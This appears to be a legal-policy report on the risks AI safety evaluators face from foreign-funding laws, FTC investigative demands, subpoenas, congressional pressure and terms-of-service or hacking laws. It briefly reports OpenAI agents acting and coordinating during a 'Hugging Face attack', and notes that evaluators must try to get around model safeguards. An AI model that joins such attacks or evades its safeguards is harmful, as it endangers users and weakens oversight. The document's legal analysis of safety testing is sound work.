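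Indian courts have recently limited the ministry's power. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court dismissed the government's challenge to an order that let the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, which is not an AI organisation, spend 2 million rupees from its reserve fund. The court held that losing registration only bars foreign funds, according to The New Indian Express' *FCRA cancellation only bars foreign funds* (2026). In November the same court set aside the cancellation of registration for another non-profit, the Socio-Legal Information Centre. Jha's *Delhi HC slams MHA for not disclosing "secret" inputs* reports that the ministry had relied on security information that it refused to show even to the judge. The judge also found the cancellation disproportionate, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

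A Bill introduced in March 2026 would let a designated authority take over assets bought with foreign money when an organisation's registration is cancelled, surrendered or not renewed. The authority could eventually sell the assets and keep the proceeds for the state (Hindustan Times, *Govt moves amended FCRA in Parliament*). These assets could include an evaluator's computers. The Bill would also cut the maximum prison sentence for violations from five years to one. The government says the changes would close gaps in the existing law and ensure that organisations use foreign funds only for permitted purposes (Kuruvilla, *FCRA Bill 2026*, 2026). Parliament was still considering the Bill in August (Hindustan Times, *FCRA amendments*, 2026).

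### Russia, China and the United States

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: foreign agents | Foreign support or "influence", combined with political activity, publishing to the general public or certain other activities | Join a public register, label publications, report on money and activities | Fines, blocked websites, dissolution by a court, up to two years in prison for repeated violations |
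| Russia: undesirable organisations | The Prosecutor General decides that a foreign or international organisation threatens the constitutional order, defence or security | Stop all activity in Russia | Up to four years in prison for taking part after an earlier penalty; up to six for organising |
| China: overseas non-governmental organisations | A non-profit from outside mainland China works there | Register an office with the police, with an approved Chinese sponsor, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner | Closure of the activity, confiscation, up to 15 days' detention, a five-year ban |
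| United States: Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Acting for a foreign principal in politics, public relations, fundraising or dealings with officials | Register, report every six months, label materials, keep records | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for wilful violations; court orders |

Under Russia's two laws, a "foreign agent" may keep working with that label, but an "undesirable" organisation must leave, and Russians who continue to help it risk prosecution. China's law, in force since 2017, gives the police control over which overseas non-profits may work in the country and with whom. It exempts exchanges between overseas universities or scientific institutes and their Chinese counterparts, which fall under other rules. A university centre that tests AI models might be able to use that exemption, but a campaigning non-profit probably couldn't.

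FARA is a disclosure law and does not require anyone to get permission before accepting foreign money. A "foreign principal" can be a government, a company, a foundation or an individual. According to the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the recipient becomes an agent only by acting at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A foreign grant with no instructions attached should not make the recipient an agent. The statute also covers acting for an intermediary that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part" (Department of Justice), so an organisation can't avoid the law by taking instructions from a foreign-funded American group.

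US officials disagree about how much direction from the funder a grant implies. Nineteen Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate more than 150 climate and other non-profits that received money from five European foundations, according to Fox News' *Republican attorneys general demand DOJ investigate foreign funding*. They argued that the foundations had used their grants to direct American advocacy. None of the five foundations is involved in the dispute as an AI funder, but the argument would apply equally to an AI safety group with a European donor.

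The main exemption for non-profits under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has become less certain. It traditionally covered groups that no foreign government or political party directed, provided they did not intend to promote the interests of either. The Biden administration began to weigh all the circumstances instead, according to Mondaq's *FARA And Nonprofits*. In August 2026 the Trump administration said it was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas have adopted laws similar to FARA since the start of 2025.

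### The case for disclosure and the EU proposal

Governments argue that voters and officials should know when a foreign state is paying for the advice they hear. Two recent US prosecutions support this, because both defendants hid that they were taking instructions from a foreign government. In May 2026 a jury convicted a former congressman, David Rivera, of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government in connection with a $50 million contract. The same month the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. The mayor had run a news website that published what Chinese officials directed (WilmerHale, a law firm, in Mondaq's *FARA's Future*). A House committee held a hearing in February 2026 on whether fiscal sponsors and donor-advised funds conceal foreign money, according to Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies*.

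In December 2023, the European Commission made a similar case when it proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of non-EU governments. It cited a survey in which 81% of EU citizens considered covert foreign interference a serious problem (European Parliament). Anyone paid to influence EU policy for a non-EU government would have to join a national register and keep records. The Commission's original text provided only for administrative fines, up to 1% of a non-profit's annual budget.

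The European Parliament adopted its position on the proposed directive on transparency of interest representation on 27 November 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions, and sent the text back to committee for negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states (European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025)). By 12 December 2025 the Council had reached only the progress report stage (AsktheEU's *Dec 2025 Progress report directive on Transparency of Interest Representation*). The proposal imposes no duties unless both institutions agree on a final text and member states write it into national law.

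Parliament's version of the directive excludes research, media work, normal civil society activity and general foreign funding, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. The network still fears that vague terms such as "third-country sponsor" would let national governments use the directive against critics. Governments outside the EU might also cite it to defend their own harsher laws.

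### Two European judgments

Two courts have ruled on the limits of mandatory disclosure of foreign funding. In *Commission v Hungary* (18 June 2020), the EU Court of Justice considered a 2017 Hungarian law on associations that received more than 7.2 million forints (roughly €20,000) a year from abroad. The law required them to register as foreign-supported organisations, name their larger donors and display the label on their websites and publications. A court could dissolve associations that persistently refused to comply.

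The Court accepted that states can legitimately seek transparency from organisations with significant influence on public life. But Hungary applied its rules to any association above the threshold, apart from a few exempt categories, without showing that the association had such influence or posed a real threat. The law treated foreign money as suspect in itself and was likely to make people distrust the recipients. The Court held that the law breached the free movement of capital and the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of association. Hungary repealed it in 2021.

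On 14 June 2022, in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the freedom of association of 73 Russian non-governmental organisations that the authorities had treated as foreign agents. The court found that the law defined "political activity" and "foreign funding" so vaguely that an organisation could not predict whether the law applied to it. It also found that the "foreign agent" label carried a stigma that Russia had not justified, that the extra audits and reports were burdensome, and that the fines and dissolutions were disproportionate. The court did not deny that a state may want to know who funds public campaigns.

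Under these judgments, a government has a strong case for requiring disclosure when someone lobbies on a foreign state's instructions, but a weak one when a research group merely has a foreign donor. The EU proposal leaves out general funding, so it has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than Hungary's law did. FARA also bases the duty to register on conduct, since it covers people who act at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, although it defines political activities broadly. India's treatment of CPR looks much more vulnerable, because few research institutes could have predicted that policy reports would count as current affairs programmes.

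But these standards help only organisations in countries that follow them. The first judgment binds EU member states, and the human rights court's rulings bind Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom. India, China and the United States are outside both systems. Russia refused by law to carry out the human rights court's recent rulings, and widened its foreign-agent rules from December 2022.

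### An evaluator that works across borders

A US non-profit evaluator might have a large American donor, an office in London and a contract to test models for the UK's AI Security Institute. METR is in a partly similar position, since the institute works with METR and helps fund it.

The American donor does not trigger FARA, because it is not foreign. The British government is a foreign principal, so its contract needs closer review. Running tests and reporting the results to the institute is not political activity, and FARA exempts genuine scientific work. But the exemption does not apply if the evaluator also engages in political activities for the institute.

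If the institute asked the evaluator to persuade senators to adopt British testing standards, the evaluator would have to register before starting. It would have to pay $305, file the contract, and submit a report every six months. Each researcher who took part would also have to file a form. Registering under the ordinary US lobbying law would not be enough, because the main beneficiary would be a foreign government. An evaluator unsure about a planned activity can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion, which costs $96 and normally takes 30 days.

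A separate criminal law, section 951, punishes agents of foreign governments who act in the United States without notifying the attorney general. Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents* explains that cases usually involve espionage-like or clandestine behaviour. The law exempts legal commercial transactions, and this exemption should cover an openly agreed testing contract.

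An AI safety organisation's London office can accept a grant from a private American donor without registering under Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. The scheme, which started in July 2025, covers activities directed by foreign governments, not gifts from private donors. If the office lobbied British ministers at the direction of the US government's AI testing institute, it would have 28 days to register the arrangement.

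The same American grant would have very different consequences elsewhere.

- In India, a local non-profit branch would need FCRA registration or prior permission before it received any of the money. Fees for services in the ordinary course of business do not count as foreign contributions, so a company such as Apollo Research that sold evaluations there would be less exposed than a charity.
- In mainland China, the non-profit would need a registered office or a Chinese partner, even for a short project, unless the academic exception applied.
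- In Russia, a local group that took the grant and published its test results could qualify as a foreign agent, even if the donor had no say in the work.

### AI organisations that politicians have named

There are no reports of an AI evaluator losing funding, having to register or facing charges under these laws. The nearest case involves the Centre for the Governance of AI, a UK non-profit that researches AI policy. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the centre should have registered under FARA, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He objected to its lobbying, its comments to US agencies and a San Francisco conference it was hosting with what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to the letter, which the committee published, the conference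 was about AI safety evaluations and risk thresholds. No enforcement action against the centre has been reported.

Political pressure grew in 2026, mostly over opposition to data centres. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked for a FARA investigation into groups he linked to China, and Representative Lance Gooden followed with a broader request that covered "foreign-linked nonprofits" in AI policy (Office of Congressman Lance Gooden). On 14 September, President Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Two days later, the Justice Department publicly reminded people of the penalties under FARA and section 951.

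Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, read the reminder as a threat against ordinary critics of AI, though he acknowledged that it named no particular protest. The reminder did not change the law, and agreeing with a foreign government does not make anyone its agent. An evaluator could still receive a letter of inquiry from the department's FARA unit and have to spend time and money showing that nobody abroad directs its work.

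## Subpoenas and government investigations

An evaluator can receive a legal demand for its records even if it has no foreign donors and nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Agencies and litigants often want evidence about someone else, and an evaluator that has worked inside a developer holds a lot of evidence about that developer. A US evaluator could receive such a demand from several sources.

| Demand | Who issues it | What it requires | Where the recipient objects first | How the issuer enforces it |
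|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand (CID) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A commissioner | A Commission resolution on the subject | The Commission | Federal court order |
| State investigative subpoena | The attorney general | Authority under that state's law | The attorney general or a court | Usually a state court order |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | An inquiry within the committee's authority | The committee | Contempt proceedings or a civil lawsuit |
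| Private subpoena | A lawyer for one side in a lawsuit | A pending case to which the evidence is relevant | The lawyer, then the court | Court order |

The CID matters most at present because of the FTC's inquiry into AI developers, which also covers METR.

### How a civil investigative demand works

A civil investigative demand (CID) can require documents, written answers, sworn testimony or all of these. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the FTC can issue one if it has reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to a possible violation, whether by the recipient or someone else.

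The FTC's dispute with the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) shows how the process works. WPATH is a medical non-profit that publishes treatment guidelines and does not work on AI. The FTC sent it a civil investigative demand (CID) dated 15 January 2026 while investigating claims about gender treatment for minors. *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, by the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gives the FTC's account of what followed.

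The Commission can issue a CID only if it has already passed a resolution authorising compulsory orders on the subject. The resolution can be old and broad. WPATH's CID relied on one from 2019 about health products and one from 2021 about practices affecting children. In November 2023 the Commission approved a ten-year resolution on AI products and services, so it may not need a new one to send an evaluator a CID.

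The FTC then serves the CID, which must describe the suspected conduct and the law that may apply. Once served, the recipient should stop routinely deleting relevant records, because destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. When the FTC issued a different type of compulsory order to nine companies in October 2026, National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* advised recipients to preserve chats, shared workspaces and the logs of generative AI tools. METR's logs could be very large, because it used AI agents for much of its Hugging Face analysis.

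Next, the recipient's lawyers negotiate with FTC staff, normally within 14 days. WPATH's lawyers negotiated twice, and the staff changed some requests. The staff also offered more time to comply if WPATH would accept service, give up its right to petition the Commission and keep negotiating in good faith. A small evaluator would find that offer tempting because its researchers could get on with their work, but it would lose its formal route for objecting.

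WPATH instead filed a petition to quash, which asks the Commission to cancel the CID. The usual deadline is 20 days after service, but staff can extend it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, received a CID dated 20 May 2025 and filed its *Petition to Quash* (2026) on 16 January 2026. Petitions typically combine several objections. For example, the Endocrine Society's *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand* argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority and violated the society's constitutional rights, and that the demand was too broad, burdensome and vague.

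The commissioners of the agency that issued the demand decide these petitions, and they denied WPATH's. Petitions and decisions are normally public, so an evaluator could reveal a confidential inquiry by objecting to it.

Refusing to comply with a CID carries no automatic penalty. The FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the recipient can argue its case there. The recipient starts at a disadvantage because, according to Ferguson's order, courts accept the agency's view of what is relevant unless it is "obviously wrong". Once a court orders compliance, refusal can lead to penalties for contempt.

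Enforcement is slow and expensive for the FTC too. Ferguson said in MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas* that he would not always wait for answers to a civil investigative demand (CID), and would sue a company if he already had enough evidence. That threat means less to a non-profit that the FTC may have no power to sue.

### Why a non-profit can still receive a CID

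The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to people, partnerships and corporations, but the Act defines a corporation as an organisation that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. A genuine charity generally falls outside this definition, so the FTC cannot sue it under the ban.

Section 20, which governs CIDs, uses the wider word "person" and defines it to include any "legal entity". Sullum (2026) wrote in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* that the FTC has no authority to regulate non-profits. Even if that is correct, the agency may still be able to demand evidence from them. Ferguson's order cites several Commission decisions, from 2010 onwards, that upheld CIDs to organisations the agency might have been unable to sue. A charity may have evidence that the FTC needs for a case against a company.

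The definition of "person" also covers anyone acting under the authority of state law. A research centre at a public university could therefore receive a CID, although it might have constitutional defences that a private organisation lacks.

In its order, the FTC also claims the power to check whether an organisation is really a non-profit by examining its main purpose, the benefits it gives to related companies or individuals, and whether anyone has used it to make money. In 1999 the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to act against a non-profit dental association that provided substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. METR has no comparable members, but the FTC could ask about its salaries and the free computing it receives from developers. Ferguson's order cites a ruling that "extraordinary salaries" can amount to hidden profits, but high pay would be weak evidence of hidden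 profits at an evaluator that competes with AI developers for researchers.

Apollo Research has less protection, because the FTC can both investigate and sue a public benefit corporation.

Non-profit status does not always stop the FTC from investigating or suing an organisation. The agency sued an educational transgender-health non-profit in June 2026, a month after a court ruled against its investigation, according to a post on Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* page. The post called the lawsuit baseless and outside the FTC's authority. Even if the court agrees, the organisation will have had to pay legal fees.

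### The FTC's inquiry and METR

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News reported that the inquiry had begun in the summer and that the agency planned to request information from METR (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). An official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had opened the inquiry before the Hugging Face incident. METR's investigation of that incident therefore can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may explain the FTC's interest in METR.

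The reports differed on METR's role. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described the FTC as investigating the developers and a prominent safety watchdog. The plan CBS News reported is equally consistent with treating METR as a witness. An organisation can receive a CID in either role, and a witness may spend as much on lawyers as a suspect.

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was about 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A person familiar with the matter said that demands to third-party organisations would follow.

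On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI was still the only other AI company known to have received a demand for documents.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either developer and had given no date for the testimony. There was no public confirmation that METR had received a CID, and no report that the FTC had accused it of wrongdoing.

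METR would be a useful witness because both developers had used it to analyse incidents involving their agents. Ferguson told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. METR has studied how OpenAI's agents behaved and coordinated during the Hugging Face attack, so its records could support or undermine that view. The FTC might also want to compare what the developers told METR with what they told the public.

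### Developers' secrets in an evaluator's files

An evaluator must comply with a valid CID even if it has signed a confidentiality contract with a developer. Its files may contain details of unreleased models, notes of interviews with employees, and drafts that a developer's lawyers later edited. The drafts could matter in an inquiry into deception. For example, METR's draft of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation would show what OpenAI asked it to change before publication, and might confirm METR's account that its conclusions stayed the same.

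The FTC Act limits what the agency can do with material it obtains through a civil investigative demand (CID). The public cannot get the material through a freedom-of-information request, and people outside the agency generally cannot see it without the consent of the organisation that produced it. But the FTC can use the material in its own cases and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. The FTC may also have to give the material to Congress, but if a committee asks for information marked confidential, the agency must tell the information's owner.

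Developers may doubt that these limits are enough. Ferguson also co-chairs a presidential task force on AI, as Infobae notes. An employee who spoke to an evaluator in confidence might not want any official to know. A worried developer might let evaluators read sensitive records only on its own computers.

An evaluator that received a CID could suggest that the FTC get developers' documents directly from the developers, two of which have already received CIDs. That would protect the evaluator's relationships with them and reduce its legal costs, but it would not cover the evaluator's own notes, test results and methods. The CID to Media Matters, a non-profit media watchdog, demanded studies of online advertising and "all data sets and code" needed to reproduce them, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). For an AI evaluator, a similar request would include private test questions. These stop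 being useful if they leak into a model's training data, so the evaluator would need the FTC to agree to strict handling rules before handing them over.

### Media Matters and retaliation claims

The First Amendment stops officials from using legal powers to punish an organisation for lawful speech. To win a retaliation claim, the organisation must show:

- that it engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects
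- that this activity caused the official action against it
- that the action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.

An AI evaluator would meet the first requirement easily, because a published report on a model's dangers is protected speech. Causation is harder to prove. Officials rarely admit to a retaliatory motive, so a court looks at what they have said about the organisation, when they acted and how convincing their stated reason is.

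Media Matters had unusually strong evidence that government investigations of it were retaliatory. In November 2023 it reported that Elon Musk's platform X had placed companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, which federal courts blocked as probably retaliatory. The FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand in May 2025. By then the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had appointed several vocal critics of Media Matters to senior posts at the agency, according to the journalist Jacob Sullum. The FTC said it was investigating whether groups had unlawfully organised advertisers to boycott certain platforms.

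Media Matters sued the FTC on 23 June 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily stopped the FTC from enforcing its civil investigative demand. She found that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus" (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025). In October, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review*).

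The appeals court heard argument on 13 April 2026 but never ruled. The FTC withdrew the CID and, a week after the argument, asked to dismiss the appeal. It said it no longer needed the information because it had settled its case against three advertising agencies, according to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026). Media Matters told the court that the FTC seemed to be trying to avoid an adverse decision (MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*).

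The ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* records that the two sides settled and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May. *Fight, Don't Fold*, by Media Matters president Carusone, reports that the settlement bars the FTC from ever reissuing the CID or sending the organisation a substantially similar one. It also reports that the agency stated in writing that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation. Media Matters got almost everything it wanted, but other organisations got no binding appeals ruling. In their own cases, they can cite only a temporary order and a refusal to suspend it.

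In his order in the WPATH case, Ferguson calls the Media Matters ruling non-precedential and specific to its facts. He also argues that courts may not recognise a claim based on an investigation alone, since a civil investigative demand has no legal effect until a court enforces it. One federal appeals court has held that a retaliatory investigation violates no constitutional right, and several others have suggested the same, but the Supreme Court has left the question open.

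On 7 May 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg nevertheless temporarily blocked the FTC's investigations of WPATH and the Endocrine Society because both were likely to prove retaliatory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). Two weeks later, another judge in the same court was more hesitant in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics. The judge asked whether it would set a bad precedent to call a civil investigative demand retaliatory just because officials had published a policy statement against the care that the academy supports (Foretek (2026), in *FTC's Gender Care Policy Might Not Sink Probe, Judge Says*).

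METR would have trouble proving that an ordinary civil investigative demand was retaliatory, because the FTC sent demands to the developers first and METR holds relevant records. Its case would be much stronger if officials had attacked its views on AI risk and then demanded its donor lists and records of its contacts with journalists.

Even a successful claim takes time. WPATH got its injunction 16 weeks after the date of its civil investigative demand (CID). It supported its request with 31 exhibits and sworn statements from six people, according to the docket summarised by O'Hara (2026) in *World Professional Association for Transgender Health v. Federal Trade Commission*. WPATH said that it had stopped some education and mentoring programmes because of the CID.

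Withdrawing a demand does not necessarily repair the harm it caused. The FTC also dropped its demand to NewsGuard in April 2026, but NewsGuard continued its legal challenge. *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in August the agency told the appeals court NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm from a demand that no longer existed. At a hearing in October, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

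### Going to court before the government does

An organisation that receives a demand can wait for the government to seek enforcement and raise its objections then. Waiting keeps court fees low, but the organisation may lose donors and sources in the meantime. It can also sue first, though governments often argue that such a lawsuit is premature. The FTC made this argument against Media Matters, claiming that courts had no jurisdiction over challenges brought before enforcement (MLex's *FTC moves to dismiss Media Matters suit in US court* (2026)).

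The Supreme Court considered a similar question in the spring of 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in the state, for records that included the identities of donors. First Choice sued in federal court and argued that the demand would discourage people from supporting it. The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit as premature because no state court had yet ordered First Choice to comply.

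The Supreme Court ruled for First Choice, allowing the centre to bring its First Amendment claim in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena. The decision does not mean the subpoena was unlawful, or that every recipient can sue early. An organisation still has to show that the demand is already harming its rights.

Media Matters said the *First Choice* ruling supported its own early lawsuit (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). The argument is plausible, since a federal agency's demand is no less likely to drive donors away than a state's. But *First Choice* concerned a state subpoena, and Media Matters' case settled before the appeals court could apply the ruling to a civil investigative demand (CID).

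A demand for donors' names would probably be the easiest kind for an evaluator to challenge early. Some people who fund AI safety work are employees or shareholders of AI companies, and they might stop giving if their names went to a government that disliked the evaluator's findings. An evaluator would have much weaker grounds for challenging a request for the logs of one model test.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

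A private company involved in a lawsuit can also demand an organisation's records. In a federal case, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden on the recipient, who can object or ask the court to cancel the subpoena.

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was challenging its change to a for-profit structure. The non-profits were mainly advocacy groups, not AI evaluators, and several had campaigned against the change.

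One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI representatives brought the subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI requested every message and document he had about its restructuring, and details of his conversations with former employees, congressional offices and potential investors.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was secretly supporting some of its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, which he said raised questions about transparency. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had taken no money from Musk or his associates, and had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI.

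OpenAI had a legitimate reason to find out whether Musk, its opponent in court, was funding a campaign against it. That reason would justify asking about his money and his contacts with a group. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a record of every congressional office the Midas Project had spoken to.

Weeks later Johnston said insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. This is Johnston's account, and the brokers have not publicly explained their decisions. An insurer could reasonably expect a group in a dispute with a very large company to be expensive to cover, even if it had done nothing wrong.

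Losing insurance can affect an organisation for longer than answering the subpoena does. Directors may resign if they are not insured against lawsuits, and some landlords and clients require proof of insurance before signing a contract. An uninsured evaluator might also be unable to become a notified body in the EU, because notified bodies normally need liability insurance.

A First Amendment retaliation claim against OpenAI would probably fail because the amendment restricts governments, not private companies. But a court that enforces a private subpoena is using government power, so a recipient can ask it to protect confidential membership lists and internal discussions about political campaigns.

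AI evaluators may receive private subpoenas as witnesses even if they never criticise anyone. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's safety for children, Infobae reports. In such a case, the states might seek an evaluator's test results to show that OpenAI knew about a danger, and OpenAI might seek them to show that it had looked for one.

### Congress and the Stanford Internet Observatory

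Congressional committees often begin with a letter asking for voluntary production of documents, then issue a subpoena if the response does not satisfy them. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a non-profit that supports left-leaning causes, after accusing it of withholding documents requested in earlier letters. The month before, the House science committee had asked the National Academies of Sciences about possible conflicts of interest among experts reviewing the causes of climate change. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* describes both actions. An evaluator could receive similar questions about its staff's friendships with people at AI companies or its donors' investments in those companies.

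The courts offer an organisation less protection against Congress than against an agency. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, so courts rarely block a committee's subpoena in advance. An organisation that refuses to comply risks a contempt vote and possible prosecution. A committee's letter has no legal force, but an organisation that ignores one may receive a subpoena.

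The Stanford Internet Observatory is an example of how prolonged pressure can affect a research group. It was a university centre that studied abuse and false information online, not an AI evaluator. With the University of Washington and others, it tracked false claims about the 2020 and 2022 US elections and reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans accused it of helping the government censor conservatives, which the researchers denied. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and conservative activists sued the university and some of the researchers.

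The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left that role in November 2023. In June 2024 the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. Its research manager, Renée DiResta, had left after the university did not renew her contract, and other staff were looking for other jobs. *Platformer* linked the cuts to the political and legal attacks, which it said had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, welcomed the news as a victory for free speech.

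Stanford denied that it had shut or dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out, and that work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership. It also said it was deeply concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that discouraged research.

These explanations are compatible. Founding grants do expire, but they are harder to replace when a new donor might also receive a subpoena. The election research, which had attracted the attacks, ended while the less controversial work on child safety continued. This suggests the pressure had some effect, though it could also reflect what donors wanted to fund. It also shows the limits of a university's protection, because Stanford could pay for lawyers but was free to decide which research to keep.

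On 26 June 2024, about two weeks after reports that the observatory had cut its election team, the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit that accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' actions and any harm to themselves.

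## Legal limits on testing, handling data and publishing

Evaluators have to follow laws that limit their everyday work, even if they never receive a subpoena. Legislatures wrote few of these laws with AI in mind, and a developer's contract often restricts an evaluator more than any statute does. Different rules apply at each stage of an evaluation.

| Stage | Main rules | Who can enforce them | What the evaluator risks |
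|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Terms of service, computer-access law | Developer, prosecutors | Loss of access, damages, prosecution |
| Getting past a technical lock | Copyright law | Copyright owner, prosecutors | Damages, prosecution |
| Receiving inside access | Confidentiality agreement, export controls | Developer, US Commerce Department | Loss of access, damages, having to exclude foreign staff |
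| Running the test | Laws on illegal material, computer-access law, negligence | Prosecutors, people harmed | Prosecution, compensation claims |
| Publishing | Confidentiality agreement, secrecy and export rules | Developer, government | A court order against publication, damages, prosecution |

### Terms of service and computer access

An evaluator without a special agreement is bound by the same terms of service as an ordinary customer. These terms usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which an evaluator has to attempt in order to test them. If the developer's abuse filters flag the attempts, the developer can suspend the account the same day without going to court.

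Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had already lost accounts at many companies, and that some also feared losing the chance of a job there.

Breaking terms of service is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. On this reading, an evaluator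 that submits prohibited prompts to a model through its own account does not commit a crime under the Act.

The legal risk is much greater after a developer has told an evaluator to stop using its systems. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An evaluator could face a similar claim if it returned under another name after a ban, or if it used a flaw in a model to reach other customers' data.

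Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a developer from suing, and the department can change it. It also covers only research into security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a model gives racist answers or encourages self-harm.

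Companies can also use their terms of service against researchers whose conclusions they dislike. In 2023 the social media platform X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that does not evaluate AI models but had published research on hate speech on X. The company objected to how the group had collected data. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the lawsuit, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The judge relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that target public debate, and some states have no such law.

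### The request for a copyright exemption

US copyright law bans people from getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and there is already one for good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI models for bias and other harmful output.

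The Office refused to recommend the exemption. It accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' main problems were terms of service and account suspensions. An exemption from copyright law would not stop a developer from closing an account. It was also unclear whether testing a model through its normal interface involves bypassing an access control.

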